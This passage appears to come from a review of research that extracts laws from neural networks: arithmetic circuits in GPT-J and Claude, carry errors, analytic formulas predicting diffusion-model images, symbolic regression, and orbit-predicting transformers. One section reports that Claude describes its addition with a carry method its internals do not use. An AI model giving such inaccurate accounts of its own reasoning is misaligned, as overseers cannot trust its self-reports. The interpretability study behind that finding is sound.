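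Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a sum and replacing the vector for its first number with the helix vector for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for that number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this effect, which is evidence that the formula is not just flexible enough to fit anything. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the vectors with the same number of dimensions.

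Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. They fitted each of the 4,587 most important neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When these formulas replaced the neurons' real inputs, the model performed about 75 percent as well.

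Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one, though they suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities. They know the step's inputs and outputs, but these would be the same if the model looked up the answer in a table.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement for its MLP blocks with 30 million features, then graphed which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. They held the attention pattern fixed and added error terms to the graph for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

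For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. This exact step is a lookup table, like the single-digit sums children memorise.

The model then combines the two paths. The rough path's estimate is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3, but any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would give the same answer. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the rough path estimates the size of the whole sum.

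The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18. This is strong evidence for the lookup rule, because the rule predicts the effect of an intervention on text that looks nothing like a sum.

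Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples explain a small fraction of what the model does. In the citation example, the model must also recognise that it needs to add, and they leave explaining how it does so to future work.

### Claude's own account

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before.

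Claude's description is a correct rule for addition, and it gives the right answer here. It is also partly true of the model, which does look up what 6 and 9 make, but it leaves out the rough path and describes a carry that the graph does not contain. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums by whatever method worked, so the explanation does not have to match the method.

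This applies when a model answers straight away. If it writes out the columns first, the carry becomes part of the text, and attention can copy it from there. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses four-digit sums worked this way and changes only the incoming carry, so researchers can look for the carry inside the model.

### Carries in longer sums

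Longer sums make carrying harder to avoid, because a model writes the answer from left to right. It has to know the carry into a column before it has written any of the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by asking it to add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down:

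carry potential = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the answer starts with 6.

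If the estimate includes random noise, most mistakes should happen when the carry potential is close to a whole number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a potential of 1.95 would come out as 2 instead of 1 about 16 percent of the time, but a potential of 1.51 almost never would. Wen and colleagues report that Qwen's errors follow this pattern. Their law has only one adjustable constant, the amount of noise, and it predicts mistakes, which the heuristic labels did not. It doesn't describe how the model calculates the potential.

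Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding two numbers, and all of them did poorly once the numbers were long enough. In some errors, the model shifted a number so that its digits no longer lined up. In others, where the carry potential was close to 1, it carried a 1 when the digits added up to only 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together, these two kinds of error made up 87.9 percent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

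The carrying errors were also largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it should get a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided it makes no other mistakes. At 2 percent per carry, a model would have an 82 percent chance of getting a sum with ten close carries right. This law describes only behaviour, but it agrees well with what Wen and colleagues found inside a much smaller model.

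### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between heuristics and rotation is about levels of description. Suppose *s* is the sum and a neuron's activation is

ReLU(cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10) − 0.9)

The neuron is active only when *s* ends in 5, where the cosine is 1. The cosine is 0.81 when *s* ends in 4 or 6, and lower for the other digits. These three descriptions of the neuron would all be correct: Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave that repeats every 10 numbers, Nikankin and colleagues would label it "the result ends in 5", and Lindsey and colleagues use almost the same label for a feature in Claude.

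The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to reconcile with the helix. All four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so any wave made from them that is high between 150 and 180 is just as high between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. Adding a straight line lowers one of those two ranges but raises the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark would not have run into this problem, because their sums stopped at 198. Llama's neurons multiply two such quantities together, so they can produce more patterns, but the formula would still need extending to cover three-digit numbers.

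The disagreement is about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. If the neurons in that step multiply cosines and sines, GPT-J has a general method, and the heuristics are parts of that method seen one at a time. If they work like a lookup table, the helix describes how the model stores numbers before and after the addition, but the model adds by looking up stored answers. The evidence from Claude favours a lookup table for the last digit, but Claude is a different model and may have learned a different method. Any general method in GPT-J would have to be rough, since the model gets only 80.5 percent of two-digit sums right.

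### When a list stops being a law

Whether the list of formulas counts as short depends on what it is compared with. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron has 27 constants, so describing 4,587 neurons takes about 124,000. That is far fewer than the 19 million weights that feed into those neurons. However, there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a table of the answers would be much shorter than the list of formulas. The description at the level of neurons is therefore much more complicated than addition itself. It is brief only at the level of the helix, which needs nine functions.

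Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200 neurons do better on this comparison because they cover about 500,000 possible additions with results up to 1,000. Each neuron therefore replaces many entries in a table, and "bag of heuristics" is a fair name for something between a general rule and memorisation.

Whether a list's existing entries predict the next one is a more useful test than its length. The table of single-digit sums has 100 entries, but it is still a law because one statement generates them all. Someone who had seen the entry for 6 and 9 could predict how the entry for 9 and 9 would affect a journal's date. In contrast, knowing that one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't tell anyone whether another responds to results between 180 and 210, or where that neuron's range would end. Claude's method contains both kinds of entry. Its exact path follows a table that anyone could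 complete, but the labels on its rough path, such as "near 36" and "near 92", give no rule for where the next range should be.

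## Predicting an image generator's output from a formula

All the laws described so far came from examining a trained network's weights, activations or answers. For some image generators, researchers have derived a formula from the training images and the network's design alone, then used it to predict which picture the network would produce.

### Following the score

Suppose someone adds noise to a training image, so that *x* = image + σ × noise, where σ is the noise level. (Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which changes the constants but not the argument.) The score at *x* is the direction in which to change the pixels so that *x* becomes more probable as fast as possible. In symbols, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. It has a simple form:

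score = (*D*(*x*) − *x*) / σ²

Here *D*(*x*) is the average of all the clean images that *x* could have come from, each weighted by its probability. The difference between *x* and *D*(*x*) is the expected noise, so a network that learns to estimate noise also learns the score.

To make a picture, software lowers σ in steps from a high starting value. In the simplest version, a step that halves σ moves *x* halfway to *D*(*x*). This version adds no new randomness, so the starting noise completely determines the picture. Anyone can therefore start a formula and a network from the same noise and compare their pictures pixel by pixel.

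### Why a perfect score only copies

A training set is finite, so *D*(*x*) can be calculated exactly. For training images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*D*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each weight *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and the weights add up to 1. The double bars mean the distance between two images, counting every pixel.

The smallest possible case has two training images with one pixel each, −1 and +1. If the noisy pixel is 0.2 and σ is 1, the images' weights are 40 and 60 percent, and *D*(*x*) is about 0.2, so the pixel hardly moves. If σ is 0.2, the second image has 99.995 percent of the weight and the pixel moves towards +1. Moving closer to an image raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it, so the process always ends at a training image.

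The formula is the exact solution to the problem the network is trained to solve. A network that solved it perfectly could only reproduce its training images, but real generators make new ones, so they must differ from the exact solution in some useful way.

*Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including training that stops short of the best solution and limits in the network's design. Another idea is that networks smooth the score, which produces blends of training images. Blending may explain some false images, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it doesn't explain sharp new images.

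### Two constraints and a mosaic

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the network's design. A convolutional layer applies the same small table of weights around every pixel, so each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance).

They then worked out the best possible denoiser that obeys both constraints. For a pixel *p*, it is

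*D*(*x*) at *p* = the sum of *w*(*q*) × *c*(*q*) over all training patches *q*

where *c*(*q*) is the pixel at the centre of the patch *q*, and *w*(*q*) is proportional to exp(−‖*x*ₚ − *q*‖² / 2σ²). Here *x*ₚ is the patch of the noisy image around *p*. The patches come from every position in every training image. This is the earlier formula with patches in place of whole images, but each pixel now has its own set of weights, so different parts of the picture can move towards different training images.

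Equivariance alone would permit only shifted copies of training images. A model with only locality could mix parts of different training images but not move them, so an eye in the top left corner could come only from the top left corner of some training image.

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the result with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every training patch is then a single colour, and each pixel in a finished picture must have the majority colour of the patch around it. A lone black pixel on white cannot appear, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are white. Vertical stripes two pixels wide can appear, because every patch has six pixels of its centre's colour and three of the other, but stripes one pixel wide cannot. A huge number of new images satisfy the rule, so the model can produce all of them from two training images.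 For real photographs, they proved that if the process settles, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

The formula has one adjustable quantity, the size of the patch at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict it, so they tried a range of sizes at each step and kept the one whose output best matched the trained network's. The best size started large and shrank to 3 × 3 in the last steps, so the broad layout forms first and the details later.

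### How well the formula predicts

Kamb and Ganguli tested two kinds of network on pictures no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. In the ResNet, an output pixel can depend on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels. In the U-Net, which shrinks the image internally and enlarges it again, it can depend on the whole image. They ran the formula and each network from the same 100 samples of noise and calculated *r*² between the outputs, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the median *r*² for the formula and, for comparison, for the exact score, which copies training images.

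| Training images | Network | Patch formula | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 |
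| CIFAR10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula fits the U-Net trained on faces better, at 0.90, if it takes patches only from the same position in the training images. Eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place in these photographs, and the U-Net can use the image borders to determine where a pixel is.

The formula also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes draw trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula gives the same extra legs and sleeves from the same noise. This happens because the patches in the late steps are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere.

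These figures call for some caution because the networks took 150 steps to make each picture and the formula took 20. When both took 20, agreement for the U-Net on CIFAR10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this. They also left out normalisation layers, a standard component, because these could carry information across the image.

Attention breaks the locality assumption because it lets any part of the image affect any other. For the network with attention, Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from the ResNet. Some of the network's pictures were incoherent and closely matched the formula's, while others were coherent and looked nothing like them. Pictures in the largest group looked like a recognisable object cut out of the formula's mosaic, with the background smoothed.

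### Design or data

Lukoianov and colleagues accept that locality matters but attribute it to the training images. Transformers can also make new images, although their design doesn't limit them to local patches, and most U-Nets could use the whole image. If these networks still rely on nearby pixels, they must have learned to do so in training.

The candidate is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser in which every output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. It splits images into independent patterns of variation, called principal components, and multiplies each one by

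λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is how much that pattern varies across the training set. It therefore keeps patterns that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest.

Two neighbouring pixels show how this produces locality. Neighbours usually have similar values, so suppose the pattern in which they rise together has a variance of 9 and the pattern in which they differ has a variance of 0.25. At a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 90 percent of the first pattern and 20 percent of the second. The estimate for the first pixel is then 0.55 times its own noisy value plus 0.35 times its neighbour's. At a noise variance of 0.01, these weights become 0.98 and 0.02. The filter uses neighbours less as the noise falls, which is why the patch that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure shrinks.

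Lukoianov and colleagues mapped which input pixels affect a given output pixel. On CIFAR10, the maps for a U-Net and a transformer resembled each other and the filter. On centred photographs of faces, the maps were no longer compact squares, and their shape depended on the pixel's position in the face.

They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, which made the pixels within the W vary together. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped map at the noise levels where the W stood out. This is good evidence because the theory predicted the effect of changing the training set.

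Their own formula keeps the weighted average but replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square patch with the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives a non-negligible weight. It requires no measurements of a trained network. They compared its images with those of a U-Net without attention, and added a second U-Net, trained from different random starting weights, as a reference point. The figures are *r*² averaged over 128 samples.

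| Prediction from | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does far worse here than in their own tests, but the figures are not directly comparable because the networks, the number of steps, the averaging and, apparently, the measure all differ. Lukoianov and colleagues' *r*² can be negative, when a constant would have predicted the pixels better. Kamb and Ganguli label their figures as correlations, which ignore overall differences in brightness and contrast.

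The W experiment shows that data can determine which pixels a U-Net uses, but the network's design still sets limits. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not have learned to use a pixel more than eight places away, whatever the training images contained. When they trained ResNets on the same MNIST images with a design that joined opposite edges of the image, the outputs looked more like textures than digits, as the formula predicted. Equivariance also seems to depend on the network. Lukoianov and colleagues found that adding it did not improve their formula, but Kamb and Ganguli's fit for the ordinary MNIST ResNet drops from 0.94 to 0.82 without it. Most plausibly, the data determine which pixels a network uses from among those its design makes available.

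### Larger and text-guided models

In 2026, researchers sought closer fits and used larger collections of images. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) showed that the patch formulas belong to one family. Earlier versions either counted a pixel fully when comparing patches or ignored it. Niedoba and colleagues let pixels have any degree of importance, and adjusted these values to bring the formula's output as close as possible to a trained network's. This reduced the error of all three formulas they tried, especially at intermediate noise levels.

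With this improvement, Lukoianov and colleagues' formula on CIFAR10 has 3,072 adjustable numbers for each of its 3,072 output values, or about 9.4 million at every noise level. It is no longer a short law, and fitting it requires a trained network. However, the fitted values looked much like the Wiener filter that Lukoianov and colleagues had rounded to all or nothing, so the unrounded filter may provide some of the same benefit without any fitting.

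*Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) applies formulas of this kind to ImageNet-1K, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, both with and without a label that specifies what to draw. A label is far simpler than a written prompt, and the law available for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-guided model, is much looser. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* uses the Wiener filter to explain why the path from noise to picture stays close to a flat plane containing the starting noise and the finished image, but this doesn't predict the picture itself. In a 2026 talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reported that the patch theory also predicts the output of more powerful models early in their training, which suggests that they learn something like the mosaic first and depart from it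 later.

### What reading the weights could add

Kamb and Ganguli point out that, apart from the patch sizes, they did not study the inside of a trained network, and they found even the patch sizes by comparing outputs. Their formula is therefore a law of the function the network computes, and it provides a baseline for predictions made by reading the weights. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, a description of the weights that predicted pictures with an *r*² of 0.8 would be less accurate than the formula, which does not use the weights.

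The formula is short only if we don't count the training set as part of it. For CIFAR10, it compares the noisy image with about 51 million patches from 50,000 training images, which contain 154 million numbers in total. The six main layers of Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet have about 3.5 million weights, so the network can't be storing all those images and looking up patches. It must reach nearly the same pictures by a different calculation. We would have to examine the network's internals to learn what that calculation is, or which weights to change to stop it from drawing a third trouser leg.

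In Lukoianov and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, the best formula reached 0.49 and the second network reached 0.97. Two networks with different weights therefore share a great deal that no formula in the comparison captures. Niedoba and colleagues cite earlier findings that this agreement extends to networks of different designs, and even to networks trained on separate parts of the same collection. A law describing what the formulas miss should therefore hold across many sets of weights. In networks with attention, one specific thing to look for is the step that separates an object from the mosaic around it.

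## Finding out whether a model has learned the law behind its data

Kamb and Ganguli's networks learned from photographs that no formula produced. The motion of planets, by contrast, follows a few short equations. Researchers can train a network on that motion alone and then look for the equations in it. A law that describes the network need not be the law behind its data, but here researchers already know the law behind the data and can compare the two.

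### How symbolic regression works

Ordinary regression starts from a formula, such as *y* = *ax* + *b*, and finds the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the formula too. The researcher supplies inputs, outputs and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication, 1/*x* and sine. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how a program called PySR carries out the search:

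1. It starts with several separate populations of candidate formulas.
2. It picks a few candidates from one population, usually two, and compares them on error and length. The better one usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and alters the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes one element, for instance turning *m* × *r* into *m* + *r*. A crossover swaps pieces with another good formula.
4. After a round of these contests, it simplifies the formulas (*x* + *x* + *x* becomes 3*x*) and adjusts their constants.
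5. Some formulas move to other populations, and the process repeats.

The length of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so *m* × *r* has length 3. Some operations, such as sine, can count for more. A longer formula can usually fit a little better, so the program keeps the best one it has found at each length. This list is the Pareto front. To choose from it, the program gives each formula

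score = ln(error of the next shorter formula / error of this one) / extra length

The highest score goes to the formula whose extra length brings the largest proportional drop in error.

The number of possible formulas grows very fast with the number of inputs. Symbolic regression therefore works best on a small component of a network, and someone has to choose or design that component.

### Forces from networks built to hold them

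In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues described a suitable design in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. Their graph neural network represents particles as points and their interactions as links. One small network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called the message. The software adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network converts the total into that particle's acceleration.

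We can expect the messages to represent forces because the forces on a particle add up. Applying the second network to the sum of two messages must therefore give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the outputs, so the network must be linear in the messages. If a message also has only as many numbers as a force has components, each message must be a linear transformation of the force.

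Symbolic regression can then fit a formula to each small network separately. If two networks each have *N* candidate formulas, the search covers 2*N* candidates instead of *N*² combinations. Cranmer and colleagues recovered known force laws this way and found a new formula for the excess density of dark matter halos that outperformed hand-designed ones.

SymTorch applies the method to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming library. Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiment with four kinds of force. For a repulsion proportional to 1/*r*², the last entries in one list of formulas were as follows, leaving out a scale factor and an added constant of 0.08:

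| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | *m*₂Δ*x* / *r*³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | *m*₂(Δ*x* + Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | *m*₂(Δ*x* + 0.59Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (*m*₂ + 0.06)(Δ*x* + 0.59Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Here *m*₂ is the other particle's mass, *r* is the distance to it, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical parts of that distance. The program chooses the formula of length 18, which is the true law with its two components mixed, since the horizontal part of a 1/*r*² force is proportional to Δ*x*/*r*³. The particle's own mass, *m*₁, is missing because the messages can represent accelerations just as well as forces, and accelerations are forces divided by that mass.

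The search had to find eight formulas, one for each of two message components under each of four forces. When the design limited messages to two numbers, or training gradually cut them down to two, the search found the right form for all eight, though some lacked a term or had a small constant added. When messages had 100 numbers and no restriction, it found only four. The unrestricted networks still predicted accelerations about as accurately as the restricted ones. Tan and colleagues searched only the two most important of the 100 numbers, so the missing formulas may well have been spread across the others.

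### Equations and constants

SymTorch also recovered formulas from physics-informed networks, whose training penalises outputs that break a given differential equation. From ten measurements of a cooling rod, one such network learned a temperature that the search wrote as

sin(3.144*x*) × exp(−1.981*t*)

The exact answer has π in place of 3.144 and 1.974 in place of 1.981. For a travelling wave, the search recovered the speed to three digits. For a damped oscillator, it got the damping exactly right but gave the frequency as 19.6 instead of 19.9 and missed a small phase shift. The search recovered the solutions and, for the rod and the wave, an unknown constant, but it did not discover the governing equations, which these networks had received during training.

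The Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, was a harder test. Tan and colleagues gave a network ten measurements, each a different mixture of the three variables. The network compressed the measurements to three numbers and predicted how fast those numbers would change. The search then replaced the prediction step with three formulas.

On the training trajectory, the formulas had almost twice the network's error, but on 200 new trajectories they had much less. They therefore described the network poorly, since they didn't reproduce its mistakes, but came closer than the network to the law behind the data. They still weren't the Lorenz equations in other coordinates. Two of the formulas multiply three variables together, while the Lorenz equations never multiply more than two, and a linear change of coordinates can't alter that.

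### Formulas in place of language-model layers

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, has 28 layers, and each MLP block takes in 1,536 numbers. That is too many for symbolic regression, so Tan and colleagues compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to eight, then searched for eight formulas relating the compressed input to the compressed output. They replaced the least important blocks first. They measured prediction quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. The original model's perplexity was 10.8.

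| Blocks replaced | Gain in speed | Rise in perplexity with formulas | Rise with blocks simply removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 2.55 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 6.38 | 9.26 |

The last column is the baseline. Removing the blocks outright made the model about as fast as replacing them with formulas, and the formulas repaired only a fifth to a third of the damage from removal. Most of the loss with the formulas came from compressing the blocks' inputs and outputs. When Tan and colleagues applied this compression but kept the real blocks, perplexity rose about as much as it did with the formulas, for up to three blocks. In the second layer, however, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

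This is not yet a compelling way to speed up a model. In the same comparison, Llama 3.2 1B was faster than the version of Qwen with seven blocks replaced and had a lower perplexity (14.2 against 17.2). The formulas are also a limited reading of the model, because they describe only eight directions in each block's output and their variables are statistical summaries with no known meaning. Qwen differs greatly from the particle networks in this respect, because nothing in its design forces one block to hold one quantity.

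### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer without such a design would learn Newton's law from orbits. They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, with each coordinate rounded and encoded as one of 7,000 tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

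Orbits can be predicted well without Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler did so in the 17th century by fitting ellipses, without knowing why planets followed them. Newton's law, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², explains the ellipses and can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as forces.

To distinguish the two, Vafa and colleagues looked at the model's inductive bias, which is the kind of guess a learner favours when a few examples leave many answers open. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, together called the state. Their inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

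1. Invent a small set of examples whose outputs depend only on the state. For orbits, each set had 100 examples, and the output was a random weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the set, which means training it a little further.
3. Record the copy's predictions for inputs outside the set.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets, and check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions, as they do from a comparison model that receives the state directly.

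The orbit model did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then tested forces directly. They fine-tuned the model on the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on the predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas, including

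*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five don't contain the distance *r*. The comparison model found the two training examples with the most similar true states and based its prediction on their forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. Each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. One network computes one function, so five unrelated formulas can't all describe it. Its predictions were probably so inaccurate that no short formula fitted them well, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. This doesn't affect the evidence that the predicted forces were wrong.

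They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates at 450 points and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor. All three models date from 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate starts training with a random vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. In the trained model that Vafa and colleagues released, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers recovered the coordinate with an *R*² of only 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these estimates became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the model can't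 calculate the distance used in Newton's law.

In smaller experiments on a swinging motion, they found a formula for the missing accuracy:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *D* is the number in the training data. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the shortfall by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by only 2.2. Fewer tokens therefore help more than extra data, at the cost of coarser positions.

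This can't be the whole explanation, because the original model predicted positions extremely well. It must have represented them accurately in some form, perhaps in later layers or in a way that a weighted sum misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

They next trained transformers directly on the coordinates instead of on tokens. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to correct such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than the best model with tokens. It still had not learned Newton's law.

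The difference came from how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, weighted sums of its activations gave the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but gave the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they gave the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

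There is a simple reason why two positions favour forces. Over a short interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To do better, the model has to compute the acceleration, which here depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun. But if the model predicts the next position accurately, simple arithmetic gives the force from that prediction and the two inputs. One would therefore expect to find the force in the activations, which makes finding it weaker evidence that the model has learned the law. The sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so the experiment could not show whether the model had learned how force depends on mass.

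The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions because 100 noisy positions determine an ellipse better than two positions determine a force. Training for accuracy can therefore favour a law other than the one the researcher is looking for. Kepler's ellipses are also a true law of these data, but the model that found them would fail a test for Newton's law.

### A rule entry that training never showed

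Vafa and colleagues suspected that their models relied on narrow heuristics. A stronger claim is that transformers can only interpolate, predicting new cases from similar training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests this claim with a task in which interpolation must give the wrong answer.

The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Suppose training never shows the result for 111, which is 1. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that copies its nearest examples will answer 0. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must make this mistake.

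The missing entry still affects later steps. If a row contains 01110, the middle three cells become 0?0, where the question mark is the hidden result. One step later, the middle cell equals the hidden result, and this value does appear in training. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps are enough to determine the hidden results, but one is not.

A two-layer transformer learned to predict four steps in a row, using its predicted probabilities at each step as input to the next. Gradient descent could then trace a later error back to the hidden entry. Only eight of 80 runs recovered the entry after 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first. For a rule with 32 entries, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, but none of ten did when the model predicted only one step.

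Gray also extracted a formula from two successful models by fitting a polynomial in the three cells. The fit was exact, but a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any eight outputs. The values of the coefficients are more informative, since those on products of cells were large, as the odd-number rule requires.

In a second task, a model had to work out which two operations connected a set of integers, write them as symbols and apply them to a new number. The training data left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations. The model did better than the comparison methods on the missing pair, but its accuracy roughly halved when Gray removed the intermediate results from its training.

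These experiments show that transformers can learn a rule that holds beyond their examples, but they don't show that the orbit model did, or how often language models do.

### What a failed recovery shows

Gray's solver suggests that, before blaming a model, one should check whether the data determine the law. The main orbit data only partly do. The sun barely moves, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, and the planet's mass can't be inferred from it. Yet the force is proportional to that mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning.

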